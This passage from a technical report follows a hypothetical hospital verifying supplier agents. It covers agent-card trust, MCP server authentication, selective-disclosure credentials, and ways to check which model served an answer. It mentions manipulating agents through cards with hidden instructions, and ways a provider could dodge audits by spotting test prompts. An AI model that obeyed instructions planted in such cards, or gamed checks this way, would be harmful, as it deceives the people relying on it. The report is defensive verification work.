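The supplier can also write a misleading card and sign it properly. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) identifies ten ways to manipulate an agent through a card. A supplier might invent an accuracy figure to rank above its competitors, or hide an instruction in the description of a skill. The hospital's agent reads the card to choose a supplier, so the attack can work before the two agents exchange any messages.

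Their defence is a detector. When they inserted attacks into real cards, their best model caught 97.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards. At those rates, if 1% of cards were malicious, about 37% of its alarms would be real. On a separate set of invented cards, the share of attacks caught ranged from 25.8% to 92.3% across nine models. The hospital could run such a detector on signed cards too.

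### How many agents use these methods

Public Agent Cards are very rare. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. Companies can also share cards through registries or directly with partners, so this count covers only the A2A agents that are open to strangers.

Connections between agents and tools are more common, and often poorly protected. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024 to give language models a standard way to reach outside data and services. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live servers:

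| How the server checks who is calling | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the unprotected servers the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records from a system a company had meant to keep internal.

The researchers then tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one security flaw in every one. Many of the flaws could lead to leaked data or a stolen account. The most common kind, found on 96.6% of these servers, involved automatic registration, which lets unfamiliar programs sign up for access without human approval. An agent that connects to new services every day needs this feature, so the designers can't simply remove it. The 119 servers aren't typical, though, because the researchers selected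 for servers with automatic registration and excluded 316 where strict company controls blocked the test.

OpenAI uses Web Bot Auth to sign requests from its ChatGPT agent, and Amazon's agent browser does so by default, according to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*. Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai, which deliver or host many websites, verify the signatures. In August 2026, Lumar still described the method as niche on the open web.

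### Work on standards

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) described a possible NIST project to demonstrate how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. They asked, among other things, how an agent should prove its authority for a specific action, and how to issue and revoke its keys. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session about the planned project, Galluzzo (November 2026) said they had received over 600 formal responses.

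In its response, SpruceID, a company that makes digital credentials, asked NIST to compare ordinary OAuth delegation with credentials that carry permissions, and to measure the security, scalability and running costs of each. This comparison would be useful because there is little evidence of how most proposed agent credentials work in use between independent companies.

NIST's project would start inside companies, where one organisation can control both the agents and the systems they use. The concept paper leaves external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. The hospital can therefore expect help managing its own purchasing agent sooner than help judging an unfamiliar supplier's agent.

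In September, NIST (2026) finalised related guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), a second blog post, followed in October. The US government faces the same problem with its own agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) quotes the official Doug Cossa as saying that the government has no unified system for identifying them across agencies.

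The IETF is working on the protocols. Its Web Bot Auth group adopted a first draft in September 2026, though the details can still change before it becomes a standard. At the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, the OAuth and WIMSE groups held a joint session, and another session, AUDIT, covered how to trace delegation between agents. Flanagan, who wrote about the meeting, expects deciding what information to send to be at least as hard as designing the mechanisms to send it.

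### Privacy

A delegation can reveal a lot about the person or organisation behind it. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline needs few of these details to sell a ticket. If the agent uses the same identifier everywhere, companies could combine their records and learn far more than any one of them knew.

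The hospital also has a commercial reason to worry, because its credential shows the supplier that the purchasing agent may spend up to €500,000. A supplier that knows this limit during negotiations has little reason to settle for €480,000.

Selective disclosure can hide some fields. In SD-JWT, one format for it, the issuer does not sign the fields directly. For each field it picks a random number, called a salt, and computes

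*h* = H(salt, field name, value).

It then signs the list of hashes. To reveal a field, the agent sends that field's salt, name and value. The supplier recomputes the hash and looks for it in the signed list. If the hashes had no salt, the supplier could work out a hidden spending limit by hashing likely values until one matched.

This lets the purchasing agent show that it may order pumps while hiding the names of its managers. This method can't prove that a hidden limit is high enough, because the supplier needs to see the number to check it. Once the parties agree on a price, the finance department could issue a new credential for exactly €480,000. A zero-knowledge proof can instead show that the limit is at least €480,000 without revealing it, though such proofs are more complex to build.

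Hiding fields doesn't prevent tracking if the agent presents the same signed list to every supplier, because the signature works as an identifier. The hospital can avoid this by giving its agent a batch of single-use credentials, each with different salts and keys. It may also be able to leave out the identity of the person who approved the purchase. Flanagan notes that a recipient can sometimes verify an agent's authority without knowing who granted it.

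### Small companies and powerful issuers

Requiring credentials can also shut out honest companies, such as a small manufacturer that can't afford a certificate. The guide from specification.website lists blocking all unsigned traffic as a common mistake with Web Bot Auth, because most legitimate browsers and many other programs don't sign their requests.

Issuing credentials cheaply and automatically would help, as it did for websites. Web Bot Auth needs only a website and a key pair, and the lowest level of KYA-OS works with existing logins. But a cheap credential usually proves less. Control of a website doesn't prove that a company can make safe pumps, so the small manufacturer still needs a way to demonstrate its record.

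Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026) propose one in *πCreds*. Their system logs in to a company's accounts, such as its bank or an online marketplace, and a language model reads the records and answers a fixed question about them. This happens inside a trusted execution environment, which signs the answer but doesn't reveal the records. The small manufacturer could prove that it has delivered medical equipment on time for three years without giving the hospital its customer list. The bank and marketplace don't have to change anything or even know about the system.

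The manufacturer could still manipulate the records. The researchers used real Amazon purchases to build a credential for knowledge of a type of product, and found that a modest amount of strategic spending noticeably changed the score. A company might similarly place fake orders with itself through a friendly firm. Whoever supplies the language model could also train it to leak private facts through small variations in its answers. Limiting the model to a few permitted answers reduces how much it can leak.

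Issuers have power over everyone who needs their credentials. An issuer can refuse a company, charge it more or revoke its credential by mistake, and the company's agent may then be unable to trade anywhere that requires that credential. Accepting credentials from several issuers reduces this problem. As with C2PA certificates, published revocation lists would keep issuers from learning which suppliers the hospital checks.

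Breckenridge and colleagues' system lets anyone verify a credential without contacting a central issuer. But their prototype runs in Google's cloud, and Google signs the report of which code ran, so the hospital would have to trust Google and the processor's maker instead of a central issuer.

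## Checking which model answered without trusted hardware

A credential can show the hospital which company runs the translation agent, but not which model wrote the translation. Suppose the company advertises Polyglot-L, the invented model in the earlier manifest, and that anyone can download its weights. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists several kinds of model substitution. The company could charge for Polyglot-L while running a smaller model, a model from another family, or a quantised copy of the right one, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory and computing time.

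Providers also serve incorrect outputs by accident, so a failed check can be the result of a bug rather than fraud. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the model from choosing its most likely words, so the model sometimes answered English prompts with Thai or Chinese characters.

How much the hospital can establish depends on what the company gives it. The company may provide only the text, or it may add either a random seed or internal values that let the hospital replay the answer, or a cryptographic proof.

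### Simple tests on the returned text

The hospital could ask the agent which model it is. When Cai and colleagues tried this, the models gave their model family and developer, but correctly answered questions about details such as their size less than 5% of the time. Models given a hidden instruction to claim to be Llama, a model from Meta, usually did so.

Classifiers trained on writing style are more accurate when the models are very different. An earlier study reported about 98% accuracy in distinguishing model families and 80% in distinguishing sizes within a family. But when Cai and colleagues tried to distinguish four models from their quantised copies, accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing.

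Model equality testing (MET) compares a batch of answers from the service with a batch from a trusted copy of the model. It calculates

MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x′*)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y′*)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)],

where *x* and *x′* come from the service, *y* and *y′* come from the trusted copy, and *k* counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If both batches come from the same model with the same settings, answers are as similar between batches as within them, and the result is close to zero. In Cai and colleagues' tests on smaller models, MET caught a fully quantised substitute less than 20% of the time, and often no more often than its 5% false-alarm rate.

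A dishonest provider can make all of these tests less reliable by sending only some requests to the cheap model, or by recognising well-known test questions and answering those with the model it promised.

### Why honest providers look different from each other

Two honest companies can run the same weights and still produce noticeably different text, because each chooses its own temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more or less common. They may also exclude the least likely words, penalise repetition, or add a default instruction to every prompt, and they rarely document these choices.

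An auditor who calibrates a test on one set of settings may flag an honest company that uses another. Widening the test to allow for every reasonable setting makes real substitution easier to miss. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, measured this loss of sensitivity for MET and for a test called RUT, which ranks each answer among 100 answers that the auditor generates locally. After calibration on a broad range of honest settings, neither test ever detected a service that used a different model for 10% of 200 short answers.

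### How API-TAIL scores an answer

The method in *API-TAIL* needs only text from the service, but the auditor must have its own copy of the advertised model. The auditor sends the service 200 prompts, gets one answer to each, and runs its copy over the answers to find out how likely the advertised model would have been to choose each token.

Let *q*ₜ,T(*y*ₜ) be the probability that the model gives to the actual token *y*ₜ at position *t* and temperature *T*. The token's surprisal is

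*s*ₜ(*T*) = −log *q*ₜ,T(*y*ₜ),

which is small for an expected token and large for an unlikely one. Some positions are unpredictable whoever writes the text, so the auditor subtracts the average surprisal *H*ₜ(*T*) that the model's own choices would have there. It adds up these differences and divides by their expected spread:

*z*(*T*) = Σ(*s*ₜ(*T*) − *H*ₜ(*T*)) / √Σσ²ₜ(*T*),

where σ²ₜ(*T*) is the variance of the surprisal at position *t*. An answer from the advertised model should usually score near zero.

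Suppose an answer has 30 tokens, and at each position the model gives one token a 90% chance and another 10%. The model would use the unlikely token about three times. An answer that uses it eight times has a *z* of about 3.04, and a score that high would happen by chance well under 2% of the time.

The auditor then aligns the temperature by trying every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeping the one at which the 200 scores add up to nearly zero. This removes shifts that affect the whole batch, such as those caused by a provider using a higher temperature. A substitute model that answers one request in ten mostly affects individual answers, so its answers can still stand out after alignment.

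Finally, the auditor counts the outliers, which are answers with *z* above 3. To set the threshold, it generates answers with its own copy under 16 to 19 honest configurations, finds the count that each configuration exceeds in only 5% of audits, and uses the largest of these counts. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was seven. If a service substitutes 10% of 200 answers, about 20 come from the wrong model, and eight outliers among them would be enough to flag it.

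### What API-TAIL caught and missed

The researchers tested 26 ordinary honest endpoints, which are online addresses where companies serve a model. Seventeen served Qwen3.8-27B and nine served Gemma-4-31B-it. The highest false-alarm rate at any endpoint was 0.069. To simulate substitution, the researchers mixed real answers from other models into answers from the advertised one. With 10% of answers substituted, the test's power (its probability of detecting the substitution) was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. Each setting paired a substitute model with either short or long answers.

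All three weaker results involved the previous release of Qwen:

| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | Power, short answers | Power, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B from an outside provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the setting with zero power, more requests did not help. Power was still only 0.07 with 400 requests and 25% of answers substituted. The same release was much easier to detect when an outside provider served it, so the substitute's serving settings may have made its answers look typical of the newer model.

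Alignment accounts for much of the method's success. Without it, power fell to zero in three of the four main tests because the threshold had to cover every honest temperature at once. The range of honest settings used in calibration also matters. Leaving out repetition penalties raised the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own service to 0.269.

Even the full calibration does not cover everything an honest provider might do. One company openly adds its own instructions to prompts, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. But companies that served the models with 4-bit weights usually passed audits with short answers. The hospital would have to decide whether either practice counts as substitution.

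An audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on one GPU, so a customer could repeat it every week. But it tests the service as a whole, so it can't show which model translated this pump report. As with other detectors, most alarms would be false if very few providers cheated.

### Replaying an answer with the same seed

A model normally picks each token partly at random, so running it twice gives different answers. The randomness comes from a generator that starts from a number called a seed. If the hospital chooses the seed, the company has almost no freedom to change the answer without cheating.

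Karvonen and colleagues use this in a method called Token-DiFR. The model gives every possible token *i* a score ℓᵢ. Common serving software then adds a random number *g*ᵢ, multiplied by the temperature *T*, and picks the token with the highest total. The checker has the same weights and seed, so it can calculate the totals itself. If the company returned token *c*, the checker computes

δ = maxᵢ(ℓᵢ + *T g*ᵢ) − (ℓ_c + *T g*_c).

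δ is zero if the checker would have picked the same token, and larger the further *c* was from being picked. The checker caps extreme values of δ, averages over many tokens, and flags the company if the average is too high.

The checker feeds the finished text through its model in one pass instead of generating the answer again, which often handles tokens three to five times as fast. A single mismatch does not invalidate the rest of the comparison, because the model still processes the company's actual text at every later position.

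In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues reported that Token-DiFR could detect 4-bit quantisation from 300 output tokens with an AUROC above 0.999, calculated only for false-alarm rates up to 1%. This is much better than the style classifiers did, and the pump report alone would probably contain enough tokens. Smaller changes took more text. Detecting 8-bit storage of the model's working memory required roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

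### Why the same computation gives different answers

The hospital cannot safely reject an answer over a single mismatched token, because even an honest company's tokens sometimes differ from the replay's. Computers round numbers after each step, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

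The order depends partly on how many requests the GPU software is processing together, so other customers' requests can affect the result. The type of chip and the software version also matter. Some models also send each token to a few specialised parts called experts, and a token may be sent elsewhere if an expert is crowded. These differences are usually tiny, but they can change the choice between two nearly tied words. A model that is generating text then continues from a different word and may produce a different answer. Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times through a Qwen model that always picked the most likely token, and got 80 different answers.

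With a shared seed, over 98% of tokens still matched in Karvonen and colleagues' tests. The checker has to tolerate the remaining mismatches, so a small cheat could go undetected. When the researchers allowed for normal differences between two types of GPU, their main score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 in one model. Using the same hardware and software as the company solved this. Special software can also make repeated runs identical on the same hardware, but a hospital that buys from many companies can't easily copy each one's equipment.

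The company also has to accept the hospital's seed and reveal how it picks tokens. If it doesn't, the hospital can set the temperature to zero, which removes the random choice, and check whether the company returned the most likely token each time. But a dishonest company could run the right model only for temperature-zero requests.

### Comparing internal activations

Activations are the numbers that pass between a model's layers. They carry more information than the chosen tokens, since two models can pick the same word for different internal reasons. In Activation-DiFR, the company multiplies a long list of activations *a* by a random matrix *P* to get a short fingerprint

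*f* = *Pa*,

and sends it with the answer. The checker calculates its own fingerprint with the same matrix and measures the distance between the two. This method detected 4-bit quantisation from just two tokens.

A matching fingerprint shows that the right model could process the text, but not that the model wrote it. The translation company could generate the translation with a cheap model, then run Polyglot-L over the finished text and send genuine fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the company would then have to do the computation it wanted to avoid. But a model can often process finished text several times faster than it can generate new text, so the cheat might still save money. Also checking the tokens with a shared seed would expose the cheat.

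### Replays in a chain of agents

A few successful replays also limit how often a different model could be misbehaving. Suppose a substitute would fail on a share ε of prompts. It passes *n* independent checks with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, turns this around: after *n* passes, we can be 99% confident that

ε ≤ 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*).

The bound is 4.5% for 100 checks and 2.3% for 200. It holds only if the test prompts resemble real ones and the company can't tell them apart. It also covers only failures that the comparison can detect.

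That comparison is difficult for ordinary prose. Zhou found that repeated answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 matched almost perfectly, with a character score of 0.987, but those from Kimi K2.5 scored only 0.169. To avoid rejecting prose that did come from the claimed model, Zhou suggests a pass mark as low as 0.10. But the average match across providers was 0.114, so a substitute could often pass. Zhou combines several measures of similarity to reduce this problem.

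If several agents handle the pump report, a single model that nobody can replay leaves a gap in the evidence. Suppose the hospital can replay the proofreader's model but not the translator's. A successful replay shows that the proofreader's model processed the English text it received, but that text may still have come from the wrong translation model.

### What a zero-knowledge proof guarantees

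A replay requires the checker to run the whole model. A cryptographic proof lets the company do the extra work instead. *zkComposer* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the server runs the model and proves the result, and the client checks the proof. The server first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them.

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim to be proved as

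*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*).

Here *y* is the answer, *W* the committed weights, *x* the prompt and *r* a random seed that the server did not choose. The function *F* includes every step of the model and the rule for picking tokens. A valid proof shows that this equation holds exactly, unless the server broke the cryptography or got extraordinarily lucky. If the company changes a pump's drift from "12%" to "4%" after the model has answered, the equation no longer holds. A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the answer reveals.

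Checking can be much cheaper than computing because random tests expose errors in large calculations. Suppose the server claims that two matrices *A* and *B* multiply to give *C*. The client can choose a random column of numbers *v* and check whether

*A*(*Bv*) = *Cv*.

For matrices with 4,000 rows and columns, this takes about 48 million multiplications, compared with 64 billion for the full product. A wrong *C* will almost certainly fail the test if the client draws *v* from a large enough set. Sable uses a more elaborate related test called sumcheck, which lets the client check a long series of calculations without holding the weights.

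The server must commit to its calculations before it learns the random test, or it could prepare errors that pass. To avoid a live exchange, most systems derive the test from a hash of the commitments. The server can't choose this hash freely, and anyone can check the proof later.

### Why the model has to use whole numbers

Rounding is a problem for proofs as well as replays, because a proof needs an exactly defined function and ordinary floating-point software gives slightly different results from one run to the next. Sable therefore converts the model to use only whole numbers, with a fixed rule for every rounding step. The company has to serve this version to its customers.

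The conversion changes the model somewhat. For Qwen2.5-32B, the whole-number version and the original preferred the same next token at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. But the converted versions of two newer models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on a general knowledge test, so many of the differences may be harmless.

Proof systems also do arithmetic modulo a prime *p*, so numbers wrap around as on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, 3 × 4 equals 5. A system that didn't check for this would let a dishonest server claim 5 as the real product. Sable uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and checks that every number stays within limits that prevent wraparound.

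### What proofs cost in 2026

On one GPU, Sable takes 92.5 seconds to prove an inference of Qwen2.5-32B with 4,096 tokens. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the converted model on the same tokens, and costs about 6.4 cents. The proof is 134.8 MiB, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. A few cents and two minutes would be reasonable for a test report that supports a €480,000 order, but not for every short message between two agents.

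Sable is not zero-knowledge, so each proof reveals a little about the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak them. Sable therefore suits models with public weights, such as Polyglot-L.

Anthropic's FlashProve hides the model's weights. According to Solberg's comparison, it works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters, and produces a proof of about 18.8 MB per request. One GPU proves about 111 tokens per second when it handles 24 requests together. By default, a proof checks only one token of the answer. An optional setting checks the whole answer by a looser standard. Neither setting checks random sampling.

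In other estimates, proving time varies widely with the system and the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports published proving times of 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, and measured a slowdown of 249 to 341 times for one layer in its own test. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately in two parts. Each part needs only about 3.6 KB of proof, but proving one of them took about 6.3 seconds even for very small models.

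*Beyond Training* (September 2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined sold zero-knowledge proofs of inference as a product, and it described their cost for frontier models as far beyond commercial viability. FlashProve and Sable have since made that judgement look less certain for mid-sized and some large models, but a hospital still can't expect a typical supplier to offer these proofs.

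### Checking random paths through the network

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, avoid most of the cost by checking only a tiny part of the calculation. Their protocol, from March 2026, works like this:

1. The company publishes a Merkle root of the model's weights, the same kind of hash that can cover a chain of signed records.
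2. It runs the model, records every activation, and sends the hospital the answer with a Merkle root of the activations.
3. The hospital replies with a random number.
4. The number selects one value in the output, one of the values that fed into it, and so on back to the input.
5. The company reveals the weights and activations needed to recalculate each value on this path, with proofs that they match the two roots.
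6. The hospital repeats those calculations.

For each value *a*ⱼ on the path, it checks that

*a*ⱼ = φ(Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢ),

where the *a*ᵢ are the values that fed into it, the *w*ᵢⱼ are the model's weights, and φ is a simple fixed function.

Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking isolated values at random. But the early layers of two different models may behave almost identically, so many isolated checks would pass. A path also covers the late layers and ends at an input the company can't change.

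The table shows large time savings. It includes the older proof system zkLLM, which Anchuri and colleagues ran on the same computer as their own protocol. The other systems ran on different hardware and texts, so their times are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds | 183 kB | 2.36 seconds | Yes |
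| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds | 134.8 MiB | 19 seconds | No |
| Random paths | Llama-2-7B | About 6 milliseconds | 3.4 MB | 12 milliseconds | No |

### What the random-path check gives up

Soundness is a proof system's ability to reject false claims. Anchuri and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Other-model soundness protects against a company that actually runs a different model and submits that model's activations. Full soundness also protects against a company that makes up any answer and activations it likes. Sable is designed for full soundness, while the random-path protocol has only other-model soundness for language models.

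Even the weaker guarantee depends on an unproven observation that models with clearly different outputs also seem to have different activations along almost any path. In a test of the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B on 25 texts, activations differed measurably at every layer. Attempts to forge activations with an optimisation method also failed, and none of about 3.5 million path checks came close to passing. These results are encouraging, but they cover a few attacks on one fairly old language model.

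A company that concentrates its cheating in one place is much more likely to escape detection. Suppose it runs the right model but changes a single value in a layer with 4,096 values. A random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance, or about 0.02%, of going through that value. To have an even chance of catching the change, the hospital would need about 2,800 independent paths, which would make the proof far larger.

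So the protocol could discourage the translation company from routinely using a cheap model, especially if the company would lose the contract after being caught once. It offers much less protection against a company that wants to change one important number in one report.

### Proving a random sample

A compromise is to fully prove some parts of the calculation and skip the rest. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) commits to the activations at every boundary between parts of the model, then proves a random selection of the parts. Its tests ranged from GPT-2 to a single run of Llama-2-70B. Model size remains a problem even with sampling, because holding Llama-2-70B's weights in both forms the system uses would take about 2.8 TB of memory.

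*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) applies sampling to services with secret weights. The company can keep its normal floating-point software, but each sampled step must match a reference calculation within a certified rounding error. Each check covers only one step, so small errors don't build up through the model.

If a share σ of the computation is bad, *k* random samples all miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. A provider that derives its own samples from a hash can change a random value and try again, so Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. With σ = 0.5 and 105 samples, the chance that any attempt succeeds is about

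2⁶⁴ × 0.5¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹.

The system takes 105 samples from each of three groups, or 315 in total. If the share of bad computation were 0.1, the system would need 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times the proving work to catch it with similar confidence.

At the default setting, a provider could therefore get just under half of the computation wrong in every answer, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Song chose this threshold because common ways to save money, such as switching models, affect nearly all of the computation. Changing one token in the pump report would fall well below the threshold, and Song says the system does not protect against small changes to the text.

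The fast version is also at an early stage. It took 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and Song has not yet completed the mathematical argument that this version hides the weights.

### Where detection becomes proof

Every method here can make mistakes, including a full cryptographic proof, but the chance of a mistake comes from different sources. API-TAIL's power was measured in experiments with particular substitutes, and a new one may behave differently, as the Qwen release on its developer's platform did. Sable's error probability of about 2⁻¹⁰³ comes from random tests that the company can't predict. It applies to every cheating strategy, including ones that nobody has thought of, provided that the cryptography is sound.

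Token-DiFR is closer to detection than to proof because it compares a score with a threshold that the checker sets from honest examples, although a shared seed makes it much more precise. The random-path protocol combines proof and detection. It takes its commitments and random challenge from cryptography, but the evidence that it catches other models is how differently those models behaved in experiments. FlashProve-Next has a mathematical bound that applies only above its threshold.

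This distinction matters most to the hospital when someone has a strong reason to deceive it. Statistical checks are good enough to catch a translation company that quietly cuts costs on thousands of jobs, but a supplier that wants one false figure in one report can look for whatever the checks miss.

### When the weights are secret

Many of the strongest models are available only through their developers' services. The hospital can't download these models' weights, so it can't calculate API-TAIL's scores or replay an answer.

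If the translation company resells a secret model, the hospital could still compare text by buying answers from the model's developer and using them as the trusted batch in a test such as MET. The test would have the weaknesses described above, and it would not help if the developer itself had switched to a cheaper model. One short answer proves very little, since a good model and a cheap one can both produce the same correct sentence.

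Another option is to give a trusted auditor access once. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) have an auditor give each model its own secret text watermark. A small add-on puts the watermark in the reasoning summary that the model shows users, and the auditor later tests for it to check which model wrote the summary. This requires the provider's cooperation and verifies only the summary, which can still pass if a different model writes the answer. The method also treats a quantised copy as the same model, though the auditor can test for quantisation separately.

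In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) move the replay to the provider's side. The provider sends hashes of the activations to the customer as the model runs, and trusted hardware later recalculates a random sample of the steps without revealing the weights. The customer then has to trust that hardware, which the next section examines.

A zero-knowledge proof needs neither an auditor nor special hardware, but it only shows that the answer came from the model the company committed to. The company could commit to a small model, call it Polyglot-L, and produce valid proofs for years. No calculation on the commitment can show that the model's name is accurate, because the name is a label the company chose.

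The hospital can ask for other evidence about the same commitment, such as a proof that the committed model achieved a certain score on a set of German medical translations. *Beyond Training* traces this approach to work by South and colleagues on verifiable evaluations. If the pump report then comes with a proof for the same commitment, the hospital knows that the tested model also wrote the translation. It still can't inspect the weights for a hidden flaw, or for a rule that makes the model translate one supplier's reports more generously than another's.

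## Remote attestation of hardware, code and model weights

Trusted hardware usually slows a model by only a few percent, far less than a cryptographic proof does, but the hospital then has to trust the companies that made the chips.

The translation company could run its agent in a confidential virtual machine, which is one kind of trusted execution environment (TEE). Cloud companies divide each server into virtual machines, which are managed by a program called the hypervisor. Whoever controls the hypervisor can normally read and change everything in the machines' memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, and detects tampering. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

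A protected machine looks like any other from the outside, so a dishonest company could run its agent on an ordinary server and advertise it as confidential. Remote attestation lets the hospital check whether the agent is running on a protected machine.

The IETF, an internet standards body, distinguishes three roles in attestation. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks this evidence against the chip makers' certificates and a list of expected values. The relying party uses the result to decide what to do. The hospital's agent is the relying party, and it can also act as the verifier or pay an outside service to verify the evidence.

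### One exchange from start to finish

Suppose the hospital wants its own English version of the pump report for its engineers, and its agent orders one directly from the translation company. The exchange could go like this:

1. When the company's virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its initial contents. The result is the launch measurement.
2. Software inside the machine creates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
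3. The hospital's agent sends a new nonce.
4. The software passes H(nonce, public key) to the processor. The processor puts this value in a report with the launch measurement and signs the report.
5. The GPU signs a separate report about its own state.
6. The verifier checks both signatures against the makers' certificates and compares the reports with its reference values, which are the hashes and settings it expects.
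7. The hospital's agent recomputes H(nonce, public key). If the result matches the report, it encrypts the German text so that only the holder of the private key can read it.

The last step prevents a relay attack. The translation company might own one protected machine and fifty ordinary ones. An ordinary server could get a genuine report from the protected machine and forward it to the hospital as its own. But the report contains a hash of the protected machine's public key, so the ordinary server can't decrypt what the hospital sends.

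*OpenPcc* (2026) describes a working prototype of such an exchange, with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU. Intel's verification service chooses the nonce and returns one signed token that covers both chips. Getting a token takes about two seconds, and the client's checks take 1.5 milliseconds. A token is valid for five minutes, so the client can reuse it. If one token covers 100 requests, attestation adds an average of about 22 milliseconds to each.

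The prototype's client also accepts machines that Intel's service marks as out of date. A hospital about to spend €480,000 may prefer to reject them, because old firmware can have known flaws.

### What the processor measures

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain how AMD's processors calculate the launch measurement. A small security processor on the chip loads the virtual machine's memory in blocks called pages. After each page it computes

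*d*ᵢ = H(*d*ᵢ₋₁, H(contents), address, type, permissions),

where *d*ᵢ₋₁ is the result for the previous page. Changing one byte, moving a page or loading the pages in another order gives a different final hash.

The measurement typically covers the firmware, the Linux kernel, the start-up files and the start-up options. It leaves out everything the machine loads later from a disk or the network. To cover later software, the measured start-up code can contain the disk's expected hash and refuse any data that doesn't match.

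The signed report is about a kilobyte long. It has 64 bytes that the software can fill with any data, and the software puts the hash of the nonce and public key there. The report also includes the firmware version and whether the machine allows debugging, which should be off in normal use.

AMD builds secrets into each chip during manufacturing, and the chip derives its signing key from these secrets and its firmware version. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for the chip's key. Asad and colleagues advise verifiers to keep their own copy of the root certificate, because an attacker on the network could substitute a false one. Verifiers should also check AMD's list of revoked certificates. Common validators skipped a revocation check with Nikon's camera.

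### Why the weights need their own hash

Neither the GPU's report nor the processor's identifies the language model. The client in *OpenPcc* checks that the GPU is an H100, that it started securely with debugging off, and that its firmware matches the reference values. These checks cover only firmware and configuration, so a GPU passes them whichever model it runs. The processor's launch measurement normally doesn't cover the weights, because the machine loads them after it has started.

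The measured software therefore has to hash the weights itself and sign the result. The processor signs a hash of that software. If the translation company changes the software to report a false hash of the weights, the launch measurement changes too, and the verifier rejects the machine.

The software must hash the same copy of the weights that it will use. If it hashed a file on the company's disk and then read the file again to load the model, the company could swap the file in between. The hash must also cover any adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. Otherwise, the company could load the genuine Polyglot-L with an adapter that softens every negative test result.

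### Signing the weights, input and output together

A hash of the weights shows which model the machine loaded, but the hospital needs to connect that model to its own translation. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, describe a system from October 2026 that does this. They designed it for regulators who want to observe an AI agent without seeing its weights. For each answer from a model, the software produces

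signature = Sign(*k*, H(*w*, *x*, *y*), *G*).

Here *w* is the weights, *x* is the full input, *y* is the output and *G* is the GPU's report. The private key *k* exists only inside the protected machine. KNOX hashes the weights once per run and reuses the result, because hashing them for every answer would be slow.

The processor takes about 4 milliseconds to sign something, while signing with the private key *k* takes about 0.1 milliseconds. KNOX therefore asks the processor for one report that certifies the public key belonging to *k*, and signs everything else with *k*. The evidence adds less than 1% to the running time, beyond what the trusted execution environment (TEE) already adds. Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX on an Intel processor and an H100 with open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters.

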